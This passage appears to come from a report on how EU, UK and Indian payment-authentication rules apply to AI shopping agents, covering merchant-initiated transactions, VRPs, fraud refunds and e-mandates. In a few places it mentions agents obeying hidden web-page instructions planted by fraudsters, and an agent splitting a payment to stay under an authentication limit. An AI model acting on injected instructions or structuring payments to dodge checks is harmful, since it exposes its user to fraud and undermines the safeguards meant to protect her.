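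None of the SCA provisions mentions AI agents. Recital 103 encourages PSPs to use artificial intelligence to detect fraud. The PSR defines "agent", but in payments law the word means a person or firm that provides payment services on behalf of a payment institution.

### The definition of a merchant-initiated transaction

Under Article 3(56) of the April text, a payment is an MIT only if the payer has given the payee a mandate to place payment orders using a particular payment instrument, such as her card. The mandate must be based on an agreement between them for products or services, and the payments must not need a "specific action of the payer" to trigger them. This definition closely follows the unofficial answers that the EBA published under PSD2, but it will have the force of law.

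Article 85(2) removes the SCA requirement for payee-initiated payments only to the extent that they happen "without any interaction or involvement of the payer". If the payer sets up the mandate remotely and a PSP is involved, Article 85(5) requires SCA when the mandate is set up. A gym can therefore keep charging €40 a month after one check at sign-up. According to Recital 108, lawmakers wanted a definition of MITs because firms understood them in different ways and some had abused the category to avoid SCA.

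Berryman (2026), in *An agent’s purchase is not an MIT*, applied the new definition to agents five days after the Council's vote. He argues that a customer who says "buy me this" triggers the payment herself, so it isn't merchant-initiated. He adds that the customer must give the mandate to the shop she pays, as part of an agreement with that shop, whereas a customer who instructs an agent typically gives it to the agent. Finally, he argues that SCA can be omitted only if the payer has no interaction or involvement. He concludes that an operator that wants to use the MIT rules needs the customer to give a standing mandate to the merchant itself.

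#### Who triggers the payment?

"Buy me this" is an easy case because the payment follows within moments of the request. In the boots example, 18 days pass between the request and the payment, and a price cut at a shop the payer has never heard of triggers the purchase. An operator might argue that she took no specific action on day 19, much as the owner of a prepaid wallet takes none when the provider tops up a low balance.

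The PSR's definitions make this difficult to argue. A payment order is an instruction from a payer or a payee to its own PSP, so every order is either the payer's or the payee's. A payment transaction can start from an order placed by the payer or on her behalf. Recital 13a of the draft PSD3, in the Council of the European Union's *Council's position in view of the adoption of the proposal* (2026), likewise separates payments started by the payer, or on the payer's behalf, from those started by the payee. The agent works for the payer, so its order is placed on her behalf whatever prompted it. In the wallet example, the provider that tops up the balance is also the payee.

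The shop sends the card message in every online card purchase, so sending it does not determine whether a payment is a merchant-initiated transaction (MIT).

#### Who holds the mandate?

Berryman's word "typically" allows for a workaround. The agent could be set up to accept the unknown shop's terms in the payer's name on day 19 and to grant the shop a mandate at the same time. The mandate would then be given to the payee under an agreement between payer and payee, as the definition requires.

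But the shop has a mandate from the payer only if the law treats the agent's acts as her own. In that case, she has taken part in the purchase through her agent, and the payment no longer happens without her involvement. Setting up the mandate would probably require SCA on day 19 anyway, which would mean waking her. Article 85(5) covers only mandates that involve a PSP, so the shop might try to avoid SCA by setting up the mandate without the issuer. Even then, the catch-all for risky remote actions would probably apply, and recital 108 calls for SCA when a mandate is set up, without limiting this to mandates that involve a PSP.

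Berryman therefore seems right about an instruction to buy from "any shop". The least certain part of his argument is how much contact counts as involvement, because the SCA articles don't define it. If a shop that holds a mandate writes "your boots are now €112 and we will charge you tomorrow", a customer who ignores the message is hardly involved, but one who replies that she would like the brown pair probably is.

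#### What a standing mandate allows

Suppose that on day 1 the payer picks one shop, authorises it to charge her card if the price of size 42 falls below €120 within 30 days, and authenticates that mandate. On day 19 the shop cuts its price to €112 and charges her card without any further action from her. This appears to satisfy the whole definition.

Her agent can't place the order, though, because an order on her behalf would involve her again. Berryman doesn't say this, but it limits who can build the service, since the shop's software has to watch the price and start the payment. Her agent can search for suitable shops and prepare the mandates on day 1, while she is awake to authenticate them.

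If the agent helps her set up such mandates at ten shops and they all cut prices on Black Friday, she could receive ten pairs of boots. To prevent this, the mandates would need a term that cancels the others after the first sale, and the shops would need a way to tell each other about that sale within minutes.

A large marketplace could avoid that problem if it were the payee, since one mandate could then cover boots from any of its thousands of sellers. That might suit many shoppers, but it would give the biggest platforms an advantage over an independent agent that searches the whole web.

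### Recurring credit transfers

Article 85a creates a similar route for payments from bank accounts, and it will be the first part of the new SCA rules that anyone can use. The payee requests the money, and the payer's own PSP makes the transfer without SCA. The payer and payee must have an agreement setting out the frequency and amount of payments, including when the amount can vary. The payer must have authorised her PSP to make transfers in line with that agreement and passed SCA when she set this up. Each transfer must then require no further action from her.

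The regulation would allow recurring payments to vary in amount, whereas today's exemption requires the same amount every time. A consumer who wants up to €150 of coffee and detergent a month could agree with one supermarket that it will restock her kitchen and request varying sums within that limit. She would authenticate once, and her bank would pay each request. A single transfer can also qualify, so a shop could request payment for one pair of boots in the same way.

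According to recital 109a, lawmakers wanted different payment instruments to compete on equal terms and are opening the route early to encourage innovation. For agents, the route has the same limit as a merchant-initiated transaction (MIT), because the payer must have an agreement with a payee she has already chosen. If an agent compared five supermarkets each week and ordered from the cheapest, the payer would need an agreement with each of the five, and the agent's orders might still count as further action by the payer.

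The payer keeps some protection if a charge is wrong, because these transfers come under the same refund conditions as merchant-initiated transactions (MITs). Neither comes with the unconditional right to a refund, which recital 109 reserves for direct debits.

### Tokens and outsourced checks

Article 85 settles a disagreement among banks and other firms about whether adding a card to a phone wallet requires SCA. A payer must pass SCA when she remotely orders the creation or replacement of a card token or remotely raises her spending limit. If her issuer creates a token for the agent on day 1 with a limit of €120, she authenticates then. If the agent finds nothing at that price and she raises the limit to €140, she must authenticate again, so the agent can't widen its own authority.

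SCA for creating a token does not replace SCA for the purchase. Article 85 lists token creation and payment orders separately, and only an order has an amount and a payee. If a token is issued on day 1, the €112 order on day 19 therefore still needs SCA or an exemption. Under Recital 118, the PSP should also associate the user and the token with "the respective device". That is straightforward for a phone but less so for an agent running in a data centre, where the EBA may have to explain what counts as the device.

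Some operators might prefer to check the customer themselves, perhaps with their own passkey, instead of sending her to her banking app. Article 87 requires the payer's PSP to have an outsourcing agreement with any technical service provider that provides and verifies the elements of SCA. The rule is aimed mainly at phone wallets that check a fingerprint for the bank. According to recital 119, the PSP keeps full liability if the wallet's operator fails to apply SCA, and has the right to audit that operator's security.

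An agent's operator with customers at 200 banks would need an agreement with each bank, unless a card network arranged common terms. Banks may be reluctant to sign, since each would be liable for checks that another firm carries out. An operator that only passes the customer to her bank's authentication prompt wouldn't need an agreement, because it verifies nothing itself.

Recital 120 makes technical providers and card networks liable if they fail to supply what payees or PSPs need for SCA. Their liability can't exceed the amount of the payment, €112 for the boots. The recital covers firms that serve payees or PSPs, so an agent's operator that serves only the payer seems to fall outside it. A bank that wants to recover money from that operator would then need a contract with it.

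The licensing question from PSD2 remains under the PSR, but enforcement will be stronger. The PSR defines payment initiation services much as PSD2 does, so an agent that starts bank transfers still appears to provide such a service. Recital 16 confirms that payment initiation is not a mere technical service. Article 89b bans unlicensed firms from providing payment services unless they are exempt, and national authorities will be able to order them to stop immediately.

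The regulation also keeps the exclusion for commercial agents, and the EBA is to write guidelines on it that may include typical cases. Including AI shopping agents among those cases would settle whether the exclusion covers them, at less expense than litigation.

### The boots on day 19

The agent finds the boots for €112 at a shop that has no mandate from the payer and no agreement with her. As under PSD2, the only two options are for the issuer to wake her to authenticate the payment or for one of the PSPs to use an exemption.

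Even with an exemption, both the issuer and the acquirer must monitor the payment for fraud. Article 83 may conflict with Freshfields' proposal to give fraud systems the customer's original instruction. The article limits the issuer to listed categories of data, including information on the payer, the account, the transaction, the device and the payee. An instruction to buy boots in size 42 might count as information on the transaction, but the examples in the text are details such as the amount, the currency and the time. The EBA could clarify this in the standards on monitoring that it is due to write.

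Under recital 86f, an unusual order is not in itself a reason to suspect fraud, which should help agents. If the issuer does have doubts, it should contact the payer before deciding whether to refuse the order (recital 86d), so an agent's payment may still interrupt the payer.

The monitoring duty could also determine who bears the loss if the purchase goes wrong. Under Article 83, the issuer must refund the payer if it can't give her evidence that both it and the acquirer monitored the transaction, unless she acted fraudulently. Suppose the agent buys from a fake shop that meets every condition she set. She may well have authorised the payment, so she normally couldn't claim a refund for an unauthorised payment. But she could still ask for the monitoring records, and if the shop's acquirer had skipped the check, she should get her €112 back.

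A customer whose agent bought size 41 boots might try the same argument. The article refers to "financial damage" and doesn't limit this to fraud. A court might well reject the claim, since the monitoring is meant to catch fraud and no fraud model would flag a boot size. Recital 88 also supports rejection, because it leaves disputes about the underlying purchase to the payer and payee unless national law or the customer's contract with her PSP provides for reimbursement. A PSP could therefore agree by contract to cover an agent's mistakes.

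A payer who gave the agent her PIN would face a different argument, that she was grossly negligent. Recital 82 gives the example of keeping credentials beside the card in a form that others can easily read. It also lists circumstances to weigh, including how new and complex the fraud was, whether the PSP had given clear warnings, and any known characteristics that made the user more vulnerable. A customer whose agent obeyed hidden text on a web page could point to the novelty of the attack, but a customer who had ignored a specific warning from her bank not to share her PIN with agents would have a weaker case.

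### Could the EBA write an exemption for agents?

Under Article 85(11), any exemption the EBA creates must rest on at least one of four criteria: the level of fraud risk, the amount or recurrence of the payment, the payment channel, and whether the payer is a consumer. Who or what placed the order is not one of the criteria, so an exemption for payments made by AI agents could not rest on that alone.

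The list of criteria is flexible enough to allow new exemptions. PSD2 contains almost the same criteria, apart from the one about consumers, and the EBA drafted the exemption for trusted beneficiaries under them even though none mentions a customer's list of favourite shops. The EBA could use fraud risk and amount again, for instance to exempt payments of up to €150 made with a token, where the payer set the token's spending limit under SCA and the PSP has a low fraud rate. That exemption would cover the boots without mentioning AI, and it would fit the requirement that the standards stay neutral between technologies and business models.

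Article 89 gives the EBA another option, because it allows exemptions from dynamic linking as well as from SCA as a whole. The EBA could let the payer authenticate on day 1 for a maximum of €120 and a type of shop, without linking the authentication to an exact amount and payee. This would still verify the person who gave the instruction, but it would be harder to reconcile with recital 112, because a payer who is asleep isn't aware of the amount or the payee "at all times".

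The main argument against any such exemption is Recital 108, where lawmakers state that SCA should not be circumvented. But they also criticise "unjustified reliance" on exemptions, which leaves room for justified reliance. The EBA must also balance the risk of fraud against the consumer's experience, particularly for low-value payments, and allow for innovative means of payment. A narrow exemption with a price cap looks compatible with these requirements, but a general exemption for any approved agent does not, because it would remove the check from large payments to strangers, where fraud does the most harm.

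Businesses may get an exemption before consumers do. Recital 116 lists payments by legal persons among the low-risk payments that might be suitable for exemptions. The criterion about consumers would also let the EBA treat a company's AI purchasing agent more leniently than a consumer's.

The exemption for low-risk payments could also become easier to use. According to market feedback cited in recital 115, more PSPs would adopt risk analysis if the rules were clearer. The EBA must therefore specify what makes a payment low-risk and how issuers and acquirers divide fraud between them when they calculate their fraud rates. Under one possibility mentioned in the recital, a PSP would report only the fraud for which it alone is liable.

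An issuer with a fraud rate of 0.10% can't exempt the €112 boots purchase from strong customer authentication today. If acquirers were liable for half of that fraud and the issuer no longer had to count that half, its rate would be 0.05%, low enough to exempt the payment. The agent's purchase could then go through with no special rule for agents, assuming that the EBA kept the present thresholds and the issuer agreed, since exemptions remain optional.

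The EBA will probably lack good data on payments by agents when it drafts the first version. It must also write standards on the fraud statistics that PSPs report, and could ask them to count agents' payments separately. But both sets of standards are due one year after the Regulation enters into force, so the separate figures would arrive too late to inform the first exemptions. The EBA must consult the public on its drafts before then, so card networks, shops and consumer groups can argue over an exemption for agents. It must also review the standards regularly to take account of new technology, so it could start with a cautious version and loosen it once PSPs have reported how often agents' payments are fraudulent.

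## United Kingdom: the FCA's plans for authentication and AI agents

The United Kingdom adopted PSD2 while it was an EU member and kept the rules when it left. A British payer who sends an agent to buy walking boots therefore faces the same obstacle as a German one, because when she instructs the agent, she can't authenticate a payment whose shop and price she doesn't yet know. But the British government now intends to repeal its SCA regulations and let the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises payment firms, write broader rules in their place, while the EU is preparing new detailed standards.

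### From technical standards to outcomes

Under the inherited rules, the Payment Services Regulations 2017 impose the duty to apply SCA, and technical standards contain the detail. The FCA consulted in 2018 on how firms should apply the standards, as described in Bird & Bird's *FCA releases consultation paper on regulatory technical standards for strong customer authentication*. It can now amend the British version of the standards itself under regulation 106A, a power it cited in its *Technical Standards (Strong Customer Authentication and Common and Secure Methods of Communication)* (2025).

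The FCA has already loosened some of the standards, including one for open banking, which lets licensed outside firms read a customer's bank account or start payments from it with the customer's consent. Customers previously had to reauthenticate every 90 days to keep a budgeting app connected. According to FStech's *UK watchdog scraps 90-day reauthentication rule for Open Banking*, the FCA dropped this requirement because it made customers more likely to give up on such services. Customers still have to authenticate when they first connect the app.

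The FCA also changed its standards on contactless payments in March 2026. Banks now have more freedom to decide when a customer must enter a PIN, as long as they keep risk low. A similar rule for agents might let a bank rely on a fingerprint from day 1 if it could show that such payments rarely went wrong.

The government announced the wider reform in its National Payments Vision of November 2024. In their *Joint response* (2025), a letter to the Chancellor sent a year later, the FCA and Payment Systems Regulator said the FCA would incorporate "aspects" of the technical standards into its own rules and guidance, so some of the detail may remain. The Treasury repeated the commitment on 14 July 2026 in its *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026), citing an earlier review that found the standards had reduced fraud but made paying more burdensome.

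The consultation closed on 6 October, according to the law firm Linklaters. HM Treasury's *Payments Forward Plan* (2026) scheduled the Treasury's response for the last quarter of 2026. The FCA's consultations and final rules would follow in 2027 and 2028, along with the legislation needed to make the change. These dates could slip, since the Treasury opened its consultation two weeks later than planned. Banks must apply the inherited rules until the new ones replace them.

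### The FCA's statements on agents in 2026

In its *Regulatory Priorities* (2026) for payments, published in March, the FCA's only commitment on AI agents was to consider whether regulation needed to change to support payments made by them. Its chief executive spoke more broadly in June. In *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*, Rathi (2026) told an industry audience that AI was evolving faster than traditional regulation and that the FCA was rethinking what makes a regulator effective.

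The Mills Review, the FCA's study of how AI could change retail finance, gave more detail in July. According to a summary by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, firms need to verify both the person who grants authority and the agent that uses it. The UK doesn't currently define an agent's identity. The Review warned that private verification standards might not work together, but it did not propose an approach to digital identity.

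The Review also concluded that consumers must be able to give agents authority that is bounded, revocable and verifiable. In the boots example, the authority would be limited to £120 and 30 days. The payer could revoke it on day 10 if she found a pair on the high street, and a bank could verify it before accepting an order on day 19.

In October the FCA announced that it would develop a framework covering agent identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to PYMNTS's *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). It then issued a joint statement on personal AI agents with the competition, data protection and communications regulators, the other members of the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. Their involvement matters because an agent's operator may fall outside the FCA's remit. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* notes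 that the competition authority had confirmed in March that existing consumer law applies to purchases through agents.

On 24 November, the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, reports that the FCA asked firms to consider whether to accept payments instructed by an AI agent or made from a digital wallet that an agent controls, and what liabilities they might take on by doing so. The FCA therefore neither banned nor approved these payments.

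A firm that deals with customers' agents has to work out how to recognise an agent, what the customer has consented to, what the agent may do, and how the customer can get help if something goes wrong. The firm and its senior managers remain responsible for compliance even if another company supplied the AI. Addleshaw Goddard sees this as difficult for the manager responsible for agent payments, who needs an appropriate level of control over systems marketed for their ability to act on their own.

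Whether a bank can refuse an agent probably depends on how the order arrives. If the agent logs in with the customer's password, the bank has good reason to block it. If the order comes through a licensed payment initiation firm, the bank must give that firm access to the account when the customer consents, and the use of an agent may not be enough grounds to refuse. The FCA could sensibly settle this in its planned framework.

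Stan (2026), in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*, reported that the FCA had also warned operators that calling themselves technology providers does not remove the need for authorisation. That need depends on what the agent does, and Parliament decides which activities require it. Six days after the guidance, O'Hanlon (2026), in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*, reported that the FCA wanted agents to have clear limits and had set out examples of good and poor practice.

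### How far a variable recurring payment could carry the boots

British banks already offer a mandate that could set such limits on an agent. With a variable recurring payment (VRP), the customer authenticates once and sets limits on later transfers from her bank account, such as the payee, the largest single payment, the total over a period and an expiry date. A licensed payment initiation firm can then start transfers within those limits without her taking part.

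Suppose the agent's operator has this licence, or works with a firm that does, and the payer is willing to choose a shop in advance. The purchase could then work like this:

1. On day 1 the operator asks her bank to set up a mandate for payments to that shop's account. The limits are £120 for each payment and £120 in total, and the mandate expires after 30 days.
2. Her banking app shows her these terms, and she approves them with her fingerprint.
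3. On day 19, at three in the morning, the shop cuts the price of size 42 to £112. The agent orders the boots, and the operator sends the bank a payment order.
4. The bank checks the payee, amount, running total and date against the mandate. Everything fits, so it sends the money without waking her.

The bank enforces the limits, which protects her if the agent malfunctions. If the agent orders a second pair at the same price, the bank refuses the payment because the total would reach £224. It also refuses the first order if the shop adds £9 for delivery, since £121 is over the limit.

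A VRP suits an agent better than the merchant-initiated route in the EU's new Regulation, because the firm that starts the payment acts for the payer, not the shop. A VRP also makes it easier to watch several shops. If the payer approves ten, the operator holds all ten mandates and can cancel the other nine after the first purchase. Until it does, the payer could lose up to £1,200, because each mandate has its own total limit of £120.

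The mandate doesn't cover her original instruction to buy from "any shop". Under the inherited standards, the bank needs an exemption to send the later transfers without SCA. The obvious exemption, for trusted beneficiaries, can't cover a shop she has never heard of. The bank still can't check the boot size either.

Even the version with a chosen shop may not be available yet. Commercial VRPs began in 2026 under an industry scheme that Open Banking Expo identifies as the UK Payments Initiative. The first phase covers lower-risk payments, such as those to utilities, financial firms and government. Online shopping belongs to the second phase, and in March the FCA reported only that it had "laid the foundations" for that phase.

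Starting with bills makes sense because the customer knows the payee in advance and has a continuing relationship with it. GoCardless' *The government has a clear action plan for agentic commerce* describes agent payments for bills and subscriptions as a smaller leap than one-off purchases. GoCardless collects such payments, so it has a commercial interest in their coming first, but the boots example supports its view.

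#### Could a VRP reach an unknown shop?

As a partial workaround, the payer could set up a VRP to top up an account in her own name with a wallet provider, and let the agent spend from it. On day 19, the wallet would draw £112 from her bank and pay the unknown shop. This would limit how much she could lose, but the wallet provider is also a PSP, so it would still need to authenticate her or find an exemption for the payment to the shop.

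The Treasury's consultation may offer a better solution. The government intends to create a new legal right of access for VRPs. Under it, a bank might have to let a payment initiation service provider (PISP) lodge a mandate for a series of payments "to be initiated by that PISP". The suggested wording doesn't require the mandate to name a payee. If the final law leaves this open, the payer might be able to approve a mandate limited only by amount, date and type of shop. But the government is still deciding how broad the right should be, and the FCA would also have to write authentication rules that permit such a mandate.

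### Who pays when a fraudster deceives the agent

As in the EU, the payer's PSP must generally refund a payment she didn't authorise. Malcolm Dowden, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, thinks the core issue is when an agent's payment exceeds the authority the payer gave it. A VRP prevents some disputes over authority because the bank blocks any payment outside the mandate. The harder cases are payments that fall within the mandate's limits but that the payer didn't want.

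Britain also has a reimbursement scheme for authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which a criminal tricks someone into sending money. Since October 2024, victims' banks have had to reimburse them up to £85,000 per claim, and the banks recover half from the firm that received the money. A bank may deduct an excess of up to £100 and can usually refuse to reimburse a customer who was grossly negligent. The scheme covers bank transfers within the UK but not card payments.

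The scheme appears to work well for the people it covers. The FCA and Payment Systems Regulator reported that in the scheme's first ten months, victims got back 88% of the money lost to scams within its scope, and firms closed 83% of claims within five business days.

Whether it would cover the boots depends on who the fraudster deceived. Suppose the payer falls for a fake shop's website on day 1 and approves a VRP to the shop. She is an ordinary victim of APP fraud, even though the agent triggers the transfer 18 days later. She should be able to claim the £112, but if her bank deducts the full £100 excess, she will receive £12.

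Suppose she has a future mandate that allows any shop, and the fake shop fools the agent while she sleeps. The scheme's rules define an APP scam as somebody deceiving or manipulating the consumer into making a payment. Read literally, this excludes her, because nobody deceived her. She probably couldn't get a refund for an unauthorised payment either, since the purchase met every condition she set. She would then be worse off than if she had fallen for the fake shop herself.

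If a fraudster deceives a customer's AI agent, she can't count on the law treating her as deceived, though it might if she had sent a human assistant. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026) records that the law has no recognised framework for delegating payment authority to an AI agent. Agency law would apply only if the agent's acts were those of a legal person, such as a company. A court might still treat the software as a tool the fraudster used to deceive her.

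Pinsent Masons expects the scheme will need to extend to agents that fraudsters manipulate, for example through hidden instructions or product listings. This would fit the scheme's purpose, which is to make the receiving firm share the loss so that it has a reason to keep criminals from opening accounts. That reason is just as strong when the victim is using an agent. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, which required the scheme, refers more broadly to payments made after fraud or dishonesty, so the regulator could probably cover deceived agents by changing its own rules, without a new Act.

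#### Mistakes without fraud

The scheme excludes ordinary disputes with sellers, so it doesn't help if a genuine shop sells the agent the wrong size. Freshfields suggests that the approach to APP fraud might offer an analogy for how regulators could allocate losses from agents, but the analogy is weaker for mistakes than for fraud. If the agent orders the wrong size, the shop's bank has done nothing wrong, so there is little reason to charge it half the loss. The agent's operator is best placed to prevent the mistake, yet the scheme doesn't require it to contribute. Clifford Chance's roundtable favoured allocating responsibility across the different levels of control, which could include the operator.

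Paying by VRP could also leave the customer with less protection when the shop is at fault. If she buys the £112 boots directly with a credit card and the shop sends a faulty pair, section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act lets her claim from the card issuer as well as the shop, because the boots cost more than £100. A transfer from her bank account gives her neither this right nor card chargeback. An agent that chose VRP to save the shop a card fee would give up a right that its user might want.

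### What the Consumer Duty adds

The Consumer Duty requires regulated financial firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm to retail customers, give them the information they need and help them pursue their financial objectives. It covers product design as well as complaint handling, so before a bank accepts payment orders from AI agents, it has to consider the mistakes they could make.

Suppose a bank lets customers connect agents with a default limit of £5,000 and no expiry date. A customer who only wants boots accepts the default, and her agent spends £2,000 at a fake shop. The payment may count as authorised, but the loss was foreseeable, and a lower default would have reduced it. She could complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between consumers and financial firms and can take the Duty into account. The bank would have a much stronger defence if it had asked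 her to choose a limit and shown her how to cancel the agent's access.

The Duty doesn't guarantee that she gets her money back. It contains no fixed rule on who bears a loss, and a consumer can't sue a firm simply for breaching it. It also binds only firms within the FCA's remit, so if the operator doesn't need a licence, she must rely on her contract with the operator and on general consumer law. The boundary that the FCA described in November therefore affects payers as well as operators.

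### Flexible rules and uncertain protection

The banks' trade body, UK Finance (2025), urged regulators not to add rules for agents prematurely. It wanted any intervention to be proportionate and to address specific uncertainties, with input from industry. The inherited standards support its case to some extent, since dynamic linking blocks purchases that a payer may want. The FCA can change its own rules faster than Parliament can change the law, and could tighten them again if fraud rose.

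Flexible rules also make it harder for a payer to know in advance how well they protect her. Two banks could both meet the same required outcome even if one accepted her agent's £112 order and the other woke her to confirm it. If the purchase went wrong, an ombudsman might have to decide months later whether the bank's checks had been good enough. The Payments Association says British merchants are also unsure who would be liable for a disputed £2,000 purchase by an agent.

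According to Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?*, the government's AI adoption plan for financial services identifies doubts about liability, consent and fraud as a material barrier to adoption. Pinsent Masons reports that the Treasury wants industry to lead on technical standards but is open to legislating where that would provide clarity. The FCA also plans an Agentic Policy Sprint, where firms, policymakers and technology providers can work on the rules together.

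The two sides are partly arguing about different rules. UK Finance's case is strongest for authentication, where technology changes quickly and banks have good data on fraud. Refund rules need more certainty, because a payer can't negotiate a refund after the money has gone. If a bank knew it would bear the loss when an agent was deceived, it would also have a reason to choose its authentication checks carefully, even if the FCA left the details to it.

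The Treasury could combine flexible authentication rules with refund rights fixed in legislation. It has decided to hand authentication to the FCA, and it may keep in legislation provisions that establish key consumer rights. But it has not said whether these will include the rules on refunds for unauthorised payments, and in Question 15 of its consultation it asks whether those rules need updating for agents.

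## India: e-mandate limits and agent payments on UPI

India sets fixed rupee limits for much of what the United Kingdom plans to leave to each bank's judgement. The Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank, requires two factors for almost every digital payment and publishes a list of exceptions. The exception most useful to an AI agent lets a merchant charge a recurring payment of up to ₹15,000 (about $158) while the payer is absent, as long as her bank notified her at least 24 hours earlier. An agent could use this for a weekly grocery order but not for a sale that ends the same day. UPI, India's main instant payment system, has since added two features that don't require a day's notice, and the country's first big agent pilot uses both.

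### The additional factor of authentication

The RBI's *Reserve Bank of India (Authentication mechanisms for digital payment transactions) Directions, 2025* (2025) now requires at least two distinct authentication factors for every domestic digital payment, unless the RBI has exempted it. Firms had to comply from 1 April 2026. Issuers can choose which factors to offer, and most have relied on a one-time password sent by text message.

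Unless the payer presents a physical card, at least one factor must be dynamic, meaning the proof sent with the payment is unique to it. A one-time password qualifies, unlike a reusable one. The rule is less strict than the EU's dynamic linking requirement because it doesn't expressly tie the proof to an amount and a payee. An Indian bank might therefore have slightly more room to let a payer authenticate a purchase in advance, although each proof would still cover only one payment.

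The directions don't mention AI agents. They define authentication as checking the credentials of "the customer who is originating the payment instruction". If an agent places an order while the customer is away, a lawyer could argue either that the customer originated the payment by instructing the agent or that the agent originated it. Under both readings, the credentials checked must be the customer's own.

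If a payment that breaks the directions causes a loss, the issuer must compensate the customer in full "without demur". The clause makes no exception for a careless customer. A bank that lets agents pay without two-factor authentication therefore risks having to cover the full loss, unless an exemption clearly applies.

There are six exemptions:

- small contactless card payments
- recurring payments under an e-mandate, after the first one
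- some prepaid instruments, such as gift cards
- electronic road tolls
- small offline payments
- travel bookings on company cards

The list doesn't include transaction risk analysis, the exemption that could have allowed the walking boots purchase without strong customer authentication in the EU. An Indian issuer may study the payer's location, device and habits, but only to decide whether to require checks beyond the two factors.

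The directions don't apply to cross-border payments, except for two requirements on card issuers. Issuers had until 1 October 2026 to set up a way to authenticate one-off online payments when the foreign shop or its acquirer asks for it, and a risk-based process for all online card payments abroad. If neither asks, the payment can go through on the card details alone, provided it passes the issuer's risk checks. An agent could therefore find it easier to buy from a foreign shop than from an Indian one.

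### The E-mandate Framework of April 2026

The RBI's *Digital Payments: E-mandate Framework, 2026* sets the rules for recurring payments. It took effect on 21 April 2026 and repealed eight circulars. It covers recurring payments by card, prepaid instrument or UPI (India's instant payment system) to merchants in India or abroad.

Under clause 4, the payer registers an e-mandate once, with AFA, and the issuer must record how long it lasts. The amount can be fixed or variable, and the payer can set a maximum for each variable payment. She can change or withdraw the mandate at any time, but only with AFA. An agent without her credentials therefore can't raise its own limit or cancel the mandate for her.

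Under clause 5, the first payment also needs an additional factor of authentication (AFA), but if it happens at registration, one check can cover both. Under the same clause, e-mandate payments are not subject to "any other limits / controls set by the customer", so an agent paying under a mandate is bound by the mandate's limit and not by the customer's card settings. If a customer has capped her card's online spending at ₹5,000 and her mandate allows ₹12,000, a ₹12,000 debit still goes through.

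Clause 6 requires the issuer to notify the customer at least 24 hours before each debit. The notice must give the merchant's name, the amount, the date and time, the mandate's reference number and the reason for the debit. The customer can then opt out of that debit or the whole mandate, which again requires an additional factor of authentication (AFA). Only mandates that top up road-toll tags or a national transit card are exempt from the notice requirement.

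If the payer ignores the notice, the payment goes ahead, so the notice protects her only if she reads it. She chooses whether it comes by text message, email or another channel. A payer who lets an agent manage her inbox might want to choose a channel other than email, since an agent that clears out bank messages would remove the only warning she gets about its spending.

Clause 7 requires a second notice after the debit, and this notice must also explain how to complain. The RBI added the requirement to explain the complaint process after receiving feedback on the rules.

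Under clause 8, recurring payments of up to ₹15,000 each need no AFA. The limit rises to ₹1 lakh (₹100,000, or about $1,054) for insurance premiums, mutual fund subscriptions and credit card bills. The clause's heading mentions a "velocity check", which usually means a limit on how often or how fast money leaves an account, but the text sets no cap on the number of payments or their total. Twelve debits of ₹14,000 in a month, worth ₹168,000 in total, would each fall within the limit.

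Under Clause 9, the RBI's existing limits on a customer's liability for unauthorised payments also cover e-mandates. Clause 10 bans fees for using an e-mandate, lets a mandate carry over to a replacement card, and makes acquirers responsible for their merchants' compliance.

### How the limits rose, and what happened in October 2021

The RBI's first circular on recurring card payments, in August 2019, allowed only ₹2,000 per payment without AFA. The RBI extended the scheme to UPI in January 2020 and raised the limit to ₹5,000 from January 2021. In June 2022 it raised the general limit to ₹15,000, where it has stayed since. In December 2023 it raised the limit for the three special categories to ₹1 lakh, and the National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), which operates UPI, passed this change on to banks in its own circular.

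The RBI began enforcing the rules on 1 October 2021, after giving banks and merchants six extra months to prepare. Issuers could no longer approve recurring card charges that didn't follow the new process. Where a bank or merchant had not built the systems for registration, notices and opt-outs, subscriptions stopped renewing, and customers had to register again or pay manually. On 8 October, the RBI sent the banks' association a clarification that, according to the law firm Khaitan & Co, dealt with "operational frictions", notably over the timing and content of notices and how customers opt out.

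Neither the RBI nor the card networks appear to have published how many payments failed when the e-mandate rule changed. Those figures would have helped show how much strict authentication disrupts payments, because the rule changed for the whole country on one day. Even so, a failure rate alone would combine two problems. Some payments failed because a bank's software wasn't ready, which is a one-off problem. Others presumably failed because the payer missed a request to authenticate, which will keep happening for as long as the rule is in force. Only the second kind of failure is very relevant to agents that pay while their users are asleep.

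The RBI may have found the original limits too tight, since it later raised them. Khaitan & Co attributes the changes made between 2022 and 2024 to growing volumes and what the RBI had learned about fraud risk, so customers' frustration may have been only part of the reason.

### Three purchases under an e-mandate

#### Groceries every week

Suppose a payer in Pune wants her agent to order about ₹2,400 of groceries every week. She registers a variable e-mandate with one online grocer, capped at ₹3,000 per payment and valid for one year. A single authentication covers both the registration and the first order. The grocer can then charge her for the other 51 weekly orders, worth about ₹122,400, without further AFA.

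Under the notice rule, the agent must finalize the basket early enough for her bank to notify her by 9 a.m. on Friday if the grocer is to debit her account at 9 a.m. on Saturday. If the eggs then sell out and the total falls to ₹2,310, the notice will show the wrong amount, and the framework has no rule on whether a smaller debit needs a new notice. Each mandate covers one merchant, so an agent that compares five grocers each week would need five mandates.

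#### An ₹18,000 flight

The agent finds her a return flight for ₹18,000. A one-off ticket isn't a recurring payment, so the e-mandate exemption doesn't apply and she has to authenticate. A frequent flyer with a standing mandate with a travel site would also have to authenticate under clause 8, because the payment exceeds ₹15,000 and travel is not one of the three categories with a higher limit.

The agent might try booking the outward and return legs separately at ₹9,000 each, which would bring both payments under the limit. The framework does not add the two payments together. But each debit would still need a day's notice, during which the fare could change. A bank might also reasonably treat the split as an attempt to avoid the rule.

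The agent might be able to book the same seat unattended if her employer were paying, because travel bookings on company cards are exempt. That exemption dates from 2012, and the RBI's list states no maximum amount for it.

#### A two-hour sale at an unfamiliar shop

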